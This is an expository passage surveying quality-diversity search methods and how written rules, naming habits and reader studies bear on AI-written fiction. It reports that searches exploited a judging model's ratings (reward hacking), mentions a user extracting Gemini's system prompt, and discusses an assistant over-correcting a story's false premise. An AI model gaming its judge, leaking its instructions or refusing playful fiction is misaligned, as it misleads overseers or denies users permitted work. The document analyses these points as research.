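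Developers can also enforce some rules during generation and others afterwards. A molecule generator could use a grammar to balance its parentheses and a filter to check bond counts. Conventions should not be built in, because a sonnet generator that always stops after fourteen lines can never write a sixteen-line sonnet like Meredith's.

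## Quality-diversity algorithms

A filter can remove invalid poems or molecules, but it can't find a valid one that nobody expected. Researchers in evolutionary computation worked on how to find such solutions long before language models were useful. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of some, and selects which survive. Most select for quality and tend to end up with one or a few good solutions. A quality-diversity algorithm returns many good solutions that differ in chosen ways. The approach draws heavily on experiments in which the search ignored quality altogether.

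### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, scored candidates only by how differently they behaved from earlier ones. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ),

where μ₁, …, μₖ are the neighbours. They come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when the search found them. The reference set is therefore the search's own past.

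The main test evolved small neural networks that steered simulated robots in a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. Its score was the average squared distance from a robot's finishing point to the *k* nearest others, so if *k* is 2 and those points are 3 and 5 units away, the robot scores (9 + 25)/2 = 17. A third version selected robots at random.

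| Robots selected for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed only about a third as many evaluations as the goal-seeking version (18,274 against 56,334 on average).

The maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one scores well for closeness, while a robot that has started along the real route may still be far away and score badly. Selecting for closeness therefore eliminates the robots whose descendants could have reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley call such a problem deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where a person gets free by pushing their fingers further in. Under novelty search, the second robot to enter a dead end scores almost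 nothing, so selection favours robots that go somewhere else, and eventually one reaches the goal.

Lehman and Stanley also tested novelty search on a two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. The method rewards any new behavior, even a new way of falling over, but its robots walked significantly further than robots selected for distance.

Novelty search depends on the environment to rule out most useless behaviour. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, robots could score as novel by wandering into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2. Writing resembles the open maze because there are endless ways to produce new gibberish.

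### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, described an algorithm that brings quality back without letting it take over. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptors, which are the features in which solutions should differ. For a robot, quality might be speed and the descriptors might be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals produces a grid of cells, and each cell can hold one solution. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, then works as follows:

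1. Generate some random solutions and put each in the cell that matches its descriptors, keeping the best if several share a cell.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its solution.
3. Measure the copy's quality and its descriptors.
4. Store the copy if its cell is empty or if it beats the occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time or money runs out.

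Suppose the solutions are poems, the descriptors are tone and form, and quality runs from 1 to 10. The archive starts with a happy sonnet that scores 8 and a dark sonnet that scores 6.

| | Happy sonnet | Dark sonnet | Happy limerick | Dark limerick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 6 | empty | empty |
| After update 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | empty |
| After update 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | empty |
| After update 3 | 8 | 7 | 3 | empty |

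In update 1, the program rewrites the happy sonnet as a happy limerick that scores only 3, and keeps it because the cell for happy limericks is empty. In update 2, the program picks the limerick and turns its joke about a missed train into a dark sonnet that scores 7 and replaces the old dark sonnet. In update 3, the program rewrites a copy of the new dark sonnet as a happy sonnet that also scores 7. The existing happy sonnet scores 8, so the program discards the new one, although it is a far better poem than the limerick.

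Novelty therefore determines which cell a poem competes in, and quality determines whether it wins. Because a limerick never competes with a sonnet, nobody has to specify how much quality to trade for novelty, as a weighted sum requires. But novelty has no effect within a cell. If a happy sonnet about roses scores 8 and a happy sonnet about a torn bus ticket scores 7.9, the algorithm keeps only the one about roses.

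Researchers usually judge such a search by its coverage, the share of cells it fills, and its QD score, the total quality of the solutions in those cells. In the example, coverage rises from 50% to 75% and the QD score from 14 to 18.

The bad limerick was useful because it led to a better dark sonnet. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than searching each one separately. They also report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall solution than algorithms that search only for the best one, since it explores more of the space. An empty cell may mean that no such solution can exist, as with a robot whose height and weight are physically incompatible, or only that the search failed to find one.

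### Keeping candidates that break the rules

The easiest way to enforce a hard rule in novelty search is to give every infeasible candidate a score of zero. Lehman and Stanley did this in minimal criteria novelty search, a variant that improved results in mazes without outer walls. But if the first population contains no feasible candidate, every score is zero and the search becomes random. This scoring also eliminates candidates that narrowly break the rule but might have had feasible descendants.

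*Constrained Novelty Search*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, describes feasible-infeasible novelty search, which keeps candidates that satisfy the constraints (feasible) and those that don't (infeasible) in separate populations. The algorithm selects feasible parents for novelty and infeasible parents for closeness to feasibility. Each population breeds separately, but offspring join whichever one they qualify for. If the task were to write sonnets of fourteen lines, a fifteen-line poem would be in the infeasible population, where it would be favored over a thirty-line one. Any of its offspring with fourteen lines would join the feasible population and compete on novelty.

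The method needs a way to calculate closeness to feasibility. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, evolved pictures of spaceships that had to fill at least half the width and height of the image and have no detached parts. They used

closeness = 1 − ⅓ · [max(0, 1 − 2*w*/*W*) + max(0, 1 − 2*h*/*H*) + *A*ₛ/*A*],

where *w* and *h* are the ship's width and height, *W* and *H* are the image's, and *A*ₛ/*A* is the share of the ship's pixels in detached parts. A ship that spans the full height but only a quarter of the width, with a tenth of its pixels detached, scores 1 − (0.5 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.8. A feasible ship scores 1.

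The benefit of a separate infeasible population depends on how hard feasible solutions are to find. Liapis and colleagues tested this on maps for a strategy game, in which paths had to connect all the bases and resources. About 10 in a million random large maps were feasible. When the search made new large maps mainly by combining two parents, a single-population method that scored every infeasible map zero found a feasible one in 7 of 50 runs, while the two-population method, feasible-infeasible novelty search, found one in all 50. When the search only mutated single parents, both methods succeeded in every run, and their feasible maps were about equally diverse. The two-population method found its first feasible map sooner, after about 6 generations instead of 20, but finished with 16 feasible maps instead of 32 because part of its search goes to infeasible maps.

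In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) combined the two-population idea with MAP-Elites to create constrained MAP-Elites, in which every cell holds a feasible and an infeasible population. The descriptors determine a candidate's cell, and the hard rules determine its population within that cell. Feasible candidates compete on quality and infeasible ones on how nearly they satisfy the rules. An altered copy of a candidate may land in another cell, the other population or both. When a cell is too full, the algorithm removes the weakest candidates, starting with the infeasible ones.

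Khalifa and colleagues needed this to generate levels for a game in which the player dodges dense patterns of bullets. Ordinary MAP-Elites produced poor results, partly because some candidate levels created millions of bullet sources in a fraction of a second, which greatly slowed the search. One of their hard rules therefore capped the number of sources.

An infeasible candidate's closeness to feasibility does not indicate how good its feasible descendants will be. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, trained a small neural network to predict the quality of those descendants and used its predictions to select infeasible parents. In constrained MAP-Elites, this change alone made little difference. Also breeding from the highest-scoring cells instead of random ones traded novelty for quality, raising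 average quality from 1.29 to 1.88 but reducing the share of cells filled from 6.2% to 4.3%.

### A language model as writer and judge

A program can't easily tell whether a story is a romance in the way it can measure a robot's height, so *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to make such judgments. Its method, QDAIF, is a version of MAP-Elites in which a model writes each new text from examples in the archive, rates the text's quality, and assigns it to a cell. To rate quality, the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question and used the log-probabilities of the two answers.

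"Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback" tests its method, QDAIF, on opinions about eating vegetables, with positive or negative sentiment as the descriptor, and on short stories about a spy and a politician. The stories' descriptors were genre (romance or horror), ending (happy or tragic), or both. After 2,000 iterations, QDAIF had a significantly higher QD score than every alternative on all these tasks. One alternative, which kept the 100 highest-rated texts and wrote new ones from them without regard for diversity, did not do significantly better than sampling from a fixed prompt.

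Because the language model calculated those scores, the researchers and some colleagues also rated a selection of texts without knowing which method had produced each one.

| Method | QD score from human ratings | Average quality (1 to 5) | Human and model agree on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 83% |
| Fixed prompt | 0.767 | 4.13 | 80% |
| Selection for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 | 63% |

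Two human raters agreed on the category of QDAIF's texts 80% of the time, so the model was about as reliable as a second person. In the QD scores based on human ratings, QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt almost disappeared, and people rated the fixed prompt's texts higher for quality. The sample was small and the raters were not independent of the project, but the result suggests that part of QDAIF's advantage came from optimizing its texts for the model that scored them.

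Another test used GPT-4 to fill a grid of 25 cells with poems, combining five forms (haiku, sonnet, ballad, limerick and hymn) with five tones. GPT-4 also rated the poems from 1 to 10, so a perfect grid would score 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeated rewrites of a single starting poem. QDAIF left some cells empty, including limerick cells.

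Telling GPT-4 which form and tone to aim for in each rewrite helped, but asking for a new poem in a randomly chosen form and tone, without an archive, worked about as well. The evolutionary method did better with an older version of GPT-4. If a user can name every cell and the model can write for each on request, the search adds little. It helps more when the model can't reliably meet a cell's requirements on the first try, or when the user wants each poem to build on an earlier one.

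### Learning the descriptors from people

QDAIF requires someone to put the descriptors into words. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learned them from judgements of similarity. A person sees three solutions and chooses which of two is more like the third. The method (QDHF) represents each solution as a short list of numbers *z*, which serve as its descriptors, and trains that representation to minimise

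max(0, *m* + *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂) − *D*(*z*₁, *z*₃)),

where *D* is distance and the person has judged solution 1 to be more like solution 2 than solution 3. The loss reaches zero when solution 3 is further away than solution 2 by at least the margin *m*. Because early solutions are usually poor, judgements about them may not suit the better ones that come later. QDHF therefore collects new judgements during the search and updates the descriptors.

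Ding and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach as many positions as possible. They knew the right descriptors, the coordinates of the arm's tip, and used them to simulate the judgements. The table gives QD scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the descriptors | All solutions found | Solutions in the final archive |
|---|---|---|
| True coordinates | 74.8 | 74.8 |
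| Similarity judgements, updated during the search | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| Similarity judgements, collected once | 54.5 | 31.8 |
| Best result without judgements | 53.0 | 18.3 |

With updated judgements, the search found almost as much as it did with the true coordinates. But the final archive lost much of it, because the learned cells didn't match the true ones, so solutions that belonged in separate cells competed with each other. Real people's judgements would also be less consistent than ones calculated from coordinates.

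For images, there were no true descriptors to compare with. QDHF searched for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using a model trained on human similarity judgements in place of live raters. For "an image of a bear in a national park", the learned descriptors tracked the size of the bear and the type of landscape. In a blind study with 50 participants, people judged the QDHF pictures more diverse than the highest-scoring pictures from ordinary sampling in 66.7% of responses, and less diverse in 24.8%. They also preferred the QDHF pictures overall, by 58.4% to 31.9%. The average distance between pictures rose from 0.405 to 0.517, but this is weaker evidence than the ratings because the same similarity model guided the search and measured the distance.

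### Choosing the descriptors

Bad descriptors can make a quality-diversity algorithm explore differences nobody cares about. When Bradley and colleagues used the descriptor "hero spy vs. hero politician", many stories focused on the hero and included little about how the two characters dealt with each other. The search also didn't reward variation in the narrator's point of view, because nobody had listed it as a descriptor. A language model can suggest descriptors, but they may be the usual ones.

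Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest that a coarse descriptor is fairly safe if it groups solutions that are similar. Novelty search still solved the harder maze when it recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid a robot finished in, though it needed about three times as many evaluations. It also worked with 200 recorded positions per robot. But when the only descriptor was distance from the goal, it succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats all robots equally far from the goal as identical, so a robot on the right route can look the same as one in a dead end.

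Liapis, Martínez and colleagues changed their measure of difference as the search went on. After each round, they trained a neural network to compress the spaceships found so far into a few features, and the next round looked for ships that differed in those features. They connect this to Boden's distinction between exploring a space and transforming it. The hard rules stayed the same, but the search could now reach permitted ships that it had been very unlikely to find before. However, the learned features depend on what earlier rounds happened to produce, and they may not match differences a player would notice.

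### Does the judge bring convention back?

An archive can lose some of its benefit if the model judging quality favors conventional work. Suppose the model rates a river metaphor for time at 8 and an equally good pickpocket metaphor at 7. If the archive's cells separate metaphors by tone and both are wistful, only the river metaphor is kept. Separating them by image keeps the pickpocket metaphor too, however much higher the river metaphor scores. Descriptors therefore protect unusual work best when they describe the feature that convention makes less varied. Researchers have to know that feature in advance, and for metaphors about time they identified it only by counting.

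The judge's errors matter more as the search goes on, because most cells come to hold high-scoring texts and a new text replaces an old one by scoring slightly higher. Bradley and colleagues found that their model's ratings agreed less well with people's at the top of the scale, between 0.995 and 1. They suspect that the search had found phrasings that the model rated highly but readers did not. They suggest using several different judges, which would help if the judges made unrelated errors. Jiang and colleagues' finding that models converge on similar answers gives some reason to doubt that the errors would be unrelated.

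### The cost of evaluation

MAP-Elites has to evaluate every candidate, including those it discards. Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledges that it needs a great many evaluations and proposes a version that needs fewer. The best solutions in different cells tend to have a lot in common, so this version can concentrate its search on a small part of the space.

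The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of descriptors. With five intervals each, two descriptors give 25 cells and six give 15,625. It is practical to simulate tens of thousands of maze runs, but not to have people read and judge that many poems.

When few candidates compete for each cell of an archive, winning a cell is weak evidence of quality. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to design a learning agent's observations and rewards. Each run evaluated 30 candidates and typically filled 15 to 20 cells. According to the paper, this was enough to keep the search from refining one design repeatedly, which is probably right. But with an average of 1.5 to 2 candidates per filled cell, many occupants may have had no competition, so the archive provided diversity but little selection for quality.

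Language models can reduce the waste of random changes by producing better variants, as they do in evolutionary searches over computer programs. Lim, Flageat and Cully (2024), in *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity*, showed a model a sample of the archive, with each solution's quality and descriptors, and asked for a solution with higher quality and specified descriptors. On a set of numerical and robotics problems, this usually outperformed MAP-Elites with conventional random changes for the same number of candidates. Each candidate requires a call to a language model, so the method saves the most when evaluating candidates takes much more time or compute than generating them.

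### Archives in language-model training

Developers have begun to use archives to keep a model from losing alternatives during training. The clearest example is *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, October 2026), which presents a method for writing database queries. Several different queries can answer the same question correctly, but ordinary reinforcement learning tends to leave the model with only a few of them.

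The method uses the base model to build its archive before training. A second language model reads some correct queries and lists possible approaches, including ones that have not yet appeared. A query's approach and structural features determine its cell. The base model then rewrites stored queries to follow approaches that are still missing. A program verifies each result, and the archive keeps the shortest correct query in each cell. This search filled more than twice as many cells as the initial samples had.

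Training combines GRPO with imitation of the stored queries:

loss = (1 − μ) · loss_GRPO + μ · loss_replay,

where μ is 0.05. Moussa and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and compared it with versions trained by GRPO and by three methods intended to preserve diversity or the ability to find an answer in many attempts. All of them roughly doubled the accuracy of a single answer on the main test, from 25.3% to between 52% and 56%. EliteReplay kept 62% of the base model's correct strategies, while the others kept 34–39%. In 128 attempts at a question, it produced an average of 9.1 different correct strategies, compared with 6.2 for the best alternative. The researchers identified strategies from the structure of the queries, so the gain does not depend on the labels that guided the search.

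The variety helped when a question had two valid meanings. In 128 attempts, EliteReplay covered both meanings for 27.0% of such questions, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other trained models. The untrained base model covered both for 37.0%, so the archive prevented only part of the loss. One rival method was also designed to preserve the base model's behaviour on questions that model already solved reliably, but it kept no more than 39% of the strategies. This suggests that the archive's variety matters, although the two methods differ in other ways.

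This use avoids two of the weak points because a verifier, rather than a judge's taste, decides what is correct, and the search runs only once, before training. Doing the same for stories would be harder because no program can check the entries.

*DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive to evolve varied mathematics problems while a model trains on them. A problem's quality is its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving it. A problem the model solves half the time scores 0.25, and one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09. The model being trained also rewrites the problems, and its mistakes can accumulate over successive rewrites, so the algorithm regularly puts clean problems back into some of the archive's cells. Training on the evolved problems gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning or selecting problems for learnability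 without rewriting them.

The descriptor in *DéjàQ* is the problem's setting, such as science or personal life, which the researchers chose by hand. One rewrite moves a fog bank from a city to a scientific experiment but keeps the numbers, so two cells can hold the same calculation. Other rewrites change the mathematics, but the grid does not separate the results by their mathematics. *SPARQ* (2025) describes each problem by the set of skills its solution requires, such as algebra combined with polynomial factoring, which is closer to what the model is supposed to learn. Röpke and colleagues report that *SPARQ* improved results strongly on unfamiliar kinds of problems but only a little on familiar ones. The difference in descriptors may not be the reason, because *SPARQ* also used a single round of generation followed by supervised fine-tuning.

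## Fiction and poetry

A program can check whether a database query returns the right answer, but not whether a story is worth reading. Most rules in fiction are conventions, and a writer may have a good reason to break any of them. A model that writes fiction therefore has to work out from the request which rules apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and both use these documents to shape how the models interpret such requests.

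### Written rules and creative requests

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Next come OpenAI's system rules, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which a user can override implicitly. In OpenAI's example, the model normally avoids swearing, but a user lifts that restriction by asking it to speak like a realistic pirate.

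In effect, root rules are hard rules and guidelines are conventions. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level to avoid treating users paternalistically. This suits fiction, because a novelist can get a foul-mouthed pirate without knowing about the default against swearing.

On dark themes, the firmest limits concern what an output helps people do. OpenAI lists harms that its models should never facilitate, including torture, genocide, terrorism and the creation of biological weapons. Read literally, that wording leaves room for a novel about a genocide, because depicting a crime is not the same as facilitating it. A thriller in which a chemist recites a working recipe for a nerve agent is another matter, since the recipe works just as well outside the book. (Sexual material involving children, also on the list, is harmful in itself, whatever the story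 around it.)

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision drops most of the style rules and leaves most other rules as defaults that users and developers can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds the levels of authority and the list of forbidden harms essentially unchanged, so a model playing a pirate can presumably still swear.

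OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Nearly every request for fiction is such a situation. Someone who asks for a sad story about a lighthouse, for example, leaves the plot, the narrator and the names to the model.

OpenAI also sets a limit on this judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Under this approach, if a novelist asks for a bleak final chapter, the model could point out that the ending makes an earlier scene pointless, but it should not substitute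 a hopeful ending that it expects the novelist to prefer.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, as a detailed account of the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model, Claude. Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and says the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast.

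Both approaches could produce the swearing pirate. Under the Model Spec, the request overrides a default. A model trained mainly for character has to infer that polite language would ruin the part. In 2025, OpenAI defended written defaults by arguing that deriving each answer from general principles was impractical and made models less predictable. Predictability matters much less in a short story than in output that another program has to read.

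More room for judgement doesn't necessarily make a model more adventurous, however. If no rule determines what to call the lighthouse keeper, the model falls back on habits it learned in training, which favour the usual answer. Removing style rules therefore eliminates only one source of sameness. Mowshowitz also regrets that the revision removed an instruction to be curious, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance. These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin reports.

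### How a rule for facts can spoil a story

In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such guidance is useful for factual questions. If someone asks why the Moon has its own light, the assistant should explain that it only reflects the Sun's. But a fairy tale depends on false premises, so an assistant that corrected them would be accurate but unhelpful.

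Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, recall a news report that GPT-2 wrote in 2019 about a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes. The report was fluent and plausible, and GPT-2, an OpenAI model, had received very little alignment training. Suppose an aligned assistant were given the opening of that report and replied only that unicorns are fictional.

That reply would be right for someone who thought the story was news. GPT-2 continued whatever text it was given, while an assistant has to infer why a person has sent it a paragraph about unicorns. Mowshowitz reports that under the revised Model Spec, the model should cover all the possibilities, where possible, when a request is ambiguous. Such a reply might briefly mention that no such herd exists and then continue the story.

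Another rule that could spoil fiction is "do not feign personal experiences or feelings". It comes from the system prompt of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which a user extracted. The rule is good when a chatbot speaks as itself, because a chatbot that claimed to have had a lonely childhood would be deceiving people. But it would forbid a poem with a first-person speaker if the model applied it there. Hua and Raley present the prompt as a style manual rather than as evidence that Gemini makes this error, and a capable model should be able to tell the speaker of a poem from itself.

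The four horns show why the two kinds of writing need different treatment. A unicorn has one horn by definition, so four is a mistake in an encyclopaedia, but in the story it is the detail people remember. Hua and Raley argue that an optimisation procedure can measure how improbable a text is, but not whether the improbability is an error or an invention. This is true of probability scores, but too strong as a claim about training in general, because reward models learn from human choices, and a person who enjoys the four horns can choose the answer that has them.

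Hua and Raley also point out that the KL penalty is much smaller for losing a rare idea than for acquiring one. If the aligned model stops giving answers that the reference model gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is about 0.01. If it gives half its probability to an idea that the reference model would produce once in a million attempts, the divergence is about 6.2, more than 600 times as large.

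Hua and Raley's essay makes early models look more inventive than they usually were, because the lines they quote are striking ones picked from two million GPT-2 outputs that OpenAI released. They accept that the outputs routinely went off course, that unaligned systems were "good and bad, wild and dull", and that current models can invent words more fluently than GPT-2 could. They miss strangeness that nobody asked for, though they don't want to go back to the early models. Such strangeness is hard to get from a model that has learned to take the safest option even when no rule forbids the others.

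### Elara and Elias

Character names are a simple case of such a habit. No rule requires models to call a heroine Elara, and the name is fine in any single story. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) counted the names of 88,919 characters in 44,782 stories. Twenty models wrote the stories in four languages, some from written prompts and some from pictures.

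Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name:

SR = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *N* is the number of named characters and *c*ᵢ is how many of them have name *i*. With ordinary prompts, the average was 7.3%. A model that chose equally often among 14 names would score about the same, which is very few for a writer producing hundreds of stories.

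The obvious remedy is to give the model a list of forbidden names. To see whether this works, the researchers split SR into two parts, one from names given to at least 2% of the model's characters under ordinary prompts and the other from all other names. Suppose a model names 100 characters, calling 20 of them Elara and 10 Elias, and giving each of the other 70 a unique name. SR is 4.7%. If a ban on Elara and Elias leads the model to use Mira and Theo instead, the first part falls to zero, but SR is still 4.7%.

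Real ban lists had a similar effect and moved the repetition to new names. They also made the names less believable. The share found in official population registers fell by more than half because the models began to invent names.

The researchers' own method, speculative naming, separates the names from the story:

1. The model writes the story with placeholders where the names should go.
2. It proposes several sets of names, with a probability for each set. This is verbalized sampling applied to names.
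3. A program scores each set by how often the model has used those names before, both under ordinary prompts and in the current series of stories.
4. The program picks a set at random, favouring those with high stated probabilities and low scores, and adds its names to the record.

The chance of picking set *i* is proportional to

*p*ᵢ · exp(−λ*s*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave, *s*ᵢ is the set's total score for past use, and λ controls how strongly past use counts. Suppose a story has one character, and the model gives Elara a probability of 0.6 and Ingrid 0.1. Without a penalty, Elara is six times as likely. If Elara accounts for 20% of past characters, Ingrid for none and λ is 10, Elara's weight falls to 0.08 and Ingrid becomes slightly more likely. A stricter version works as a gate: it rejects any set containing a name with a share of 2% or more and takes the most probable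 set that remains.

Speculative naming cut the average SR from 7.3% to 0.4%, which is what a model would score if it chose among 250 names with equal probability. Depending on the language, 42% to 69% of the names appeared in population registers, close to the share under ordinary prompts. The placeholders and sampling alone reduced SR by 89%, and adding the record of past names brought the reduction to 95%.

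The record tracks repetition across stories, which no instruction in a single request can do. A model that writes one story at a time can't detect that it has already written a thousand about Elara. An application that serves many people would have to keep a shared count, which is easy for names. Doing the same for plots would be much harder, because a program can replace a name in a finished story but not the plot.

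That also limits the result's value to readers, who gain little from the same plot with different names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues make no claim beyond names, and they cite earlier work that found a 7- to 9-fold gap in plot diversity between human and model writing. Changing the stimulus may help with more than names. In four of the five model families that could take both picture and text prompts, names repeated less when the story started from a picture, perhaps because a picture supplies details that a short written request leaves out. Letting the models reason first made no difference.

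At least one of these habits has a known origin. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A developer who found such a cluster could rewrite or remove it before training, which would be simpler than correcting the names in every story the model writes.

### What readers enjoy

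Different names and stranger plots are only worth having if readers get something from them. Sathya, Huang and Cheng, in *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, asked 115 people to read one story each and rate it for creativity and enjoyment. Gemini 3 Pro had written the 12 stories, on three topics in four tones. The readers then rated the story on 11 features, which the researchers grouped into four:

- novelty, which covers fresh vocabulary, an unusual plot and surprise
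- resonance, which covers emotional impact, empathy and provoking thought
- value, which covers engagement, style and logical coherence
- adherence, which means keeping to the requested topic and tone.

Each tone was meant to bring out one of these. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Tone | Novelty | Resonance | Value | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surreal | 5.29 | 4.16 | 4.34 | 5.10 |
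| Melancholic | 4.59 | 5.03 | 5.15 | 5.88 |
| Witty | 4.70 | 4.54 | 4.93 | 5.48 |
| Clinical | 4.46 | 3.54 | 4.34 | 5.95 |

The clinical stories followed their instructions most closely and moved readers least. The surreal stories were the most novel but scored well below the melancholic ones for resonance and value. The witty stories were meant to maximise value, but the melancholic ones scored higher on it.

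Sathya and colleagues then estimated how strongly each group of features predicted the two overall ratings.

| Rating predicted | Novelty | Resonance | Value | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| Enjoyment | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Novelty raised creativity ratings but did not affect enjoyment. Resonance had a larger weight than novelty even for creativity, which doesn't fit the paper's stronger claim that judgements of creativity rely primarily on novelty. Creativity and enjoyment ratings had a correlation of 0.76, although the paper sometimes suggests that the two are unrelated. Only 20 of the 115 readers put a story in the upper group for one and the lower group for the other, although 16 of those 20 found the story creative but not enjoyable.

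The details are less reliable than the general pattern. Each story had only about ten readers, and the paper gives two different weights (0.44 and 0.18) for fresh vocabulary as a predictor of creativity. It also states that a higher temperature made stories more creative and less enjoyable, but it describes no experiment that varied the temperature.

In the same study, readers who raised their creativity rating after thinking about the story's features had enjoyed it less than readers who kept the same rating (3.25 against 4.74). Sathya and colleagues take this as a sign that reflection draws attention to novelty. But the difference probably arose because people who dislike a story tend to give it a low first rating for creativity, which leaves more room to rise.

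If the main result holds up, a developer who trains a model to write unusual stories should also reward it for moving the reader. Varying the plot alone would produce stories that people admire but don't much like. Each person read only one story, so the study can't show that novelty is unimportant to readers in the long run. Someone reading their tenth story about a lighthouse keeper might enjoy a change more than these ratings suggest.

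### Effects on human writers

Many people use a model for part of the work, such as finding an idea or polishing a draft, and write the rest themselves. *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2023) tested how ideas from a model affect the stories people write. The study randomly assigned 293 people to three groups and asked each person to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked without AI, another could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and the third could request up to five. Another 600 people each rated six stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

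| Change compared with no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Usefulness here means that the story seemed appropriate, feasible and publishable. Novelty and usefulness, the two parts of the standard definition of creativity, therefore both improved, and readers also enjoyed the stories more. Individual writers faced no trade-off between novelty and convention. The drawback appeared only across the group, whose stories became more alike.

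Asking for an idea helps each writer but makes everyone's stories, taken together, less varied. The readers could hardly have noticed this loss of variety. A person who reads six stories compares them with each other and with whatever they have read before, so a borrowed idea can seem fresh even if many other writers have received a similar one.

The increase in similarity between stories was small, less than one point on a 100-point scale, and the embeddings used to measure it can reflect shared style as well as shared ideas. Resemblance to the model's ideas increased more clearly. Stories by writers who could request one idea were 4.3 points closer to a GPT-4 idea than stories written without AI, whose scores spanned less than 18 points. Access to more ideas barely reduced the resemblance between stories, possibly because all the ideas came from the same model and writers who could request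 five asked for only 2.55 on average.

The benefits went mainly to writers who scored low on the Divergent Association Task. With up to five ideas, readers judged their stories up to 26.6% better written and 22.6% more enjoyable, which brought them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing. The test is only a modest guide to creative ability, so it separates more creative writers from less creative ones only roughly. Doshi and Hauser's participants were also not professional authors, and their eight-sentence stories left little room to make an idea their own.

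A study in *Nature Human Behaviour* examined more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, essays, news articles and political speeches. According to *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary on the science news site Scimex, the arrival of ChatGPT coincided with a sharp drop in the variability of writing styles. The complexity of the language then continued to fall as the use of language models increased, but the overall meaning of the texts did not change.

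A change that coincides with ChatGPT's release could have other causes, such as a shift in who posts online. The study also includes a more direct test, which compared people's original writing with versions edited by language models. The writers had filled in a questionnaire about their personal traits, and the researchers inferred those traits less accurately from the edited versions, so the editing had removed some of what distinguished one writer from another.

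The two studies find sameness in different places, perhaps because people used the models differently. Editing keeps what a writer wanted to say and replaces some of the wording, while a suggested idea affects the story before the writer starts. A novelist who has a chatbot polish a finished chapter mostly risks losing some of their own voice, but one who asks it for an opening idea risks writing the same story as other people who asked.

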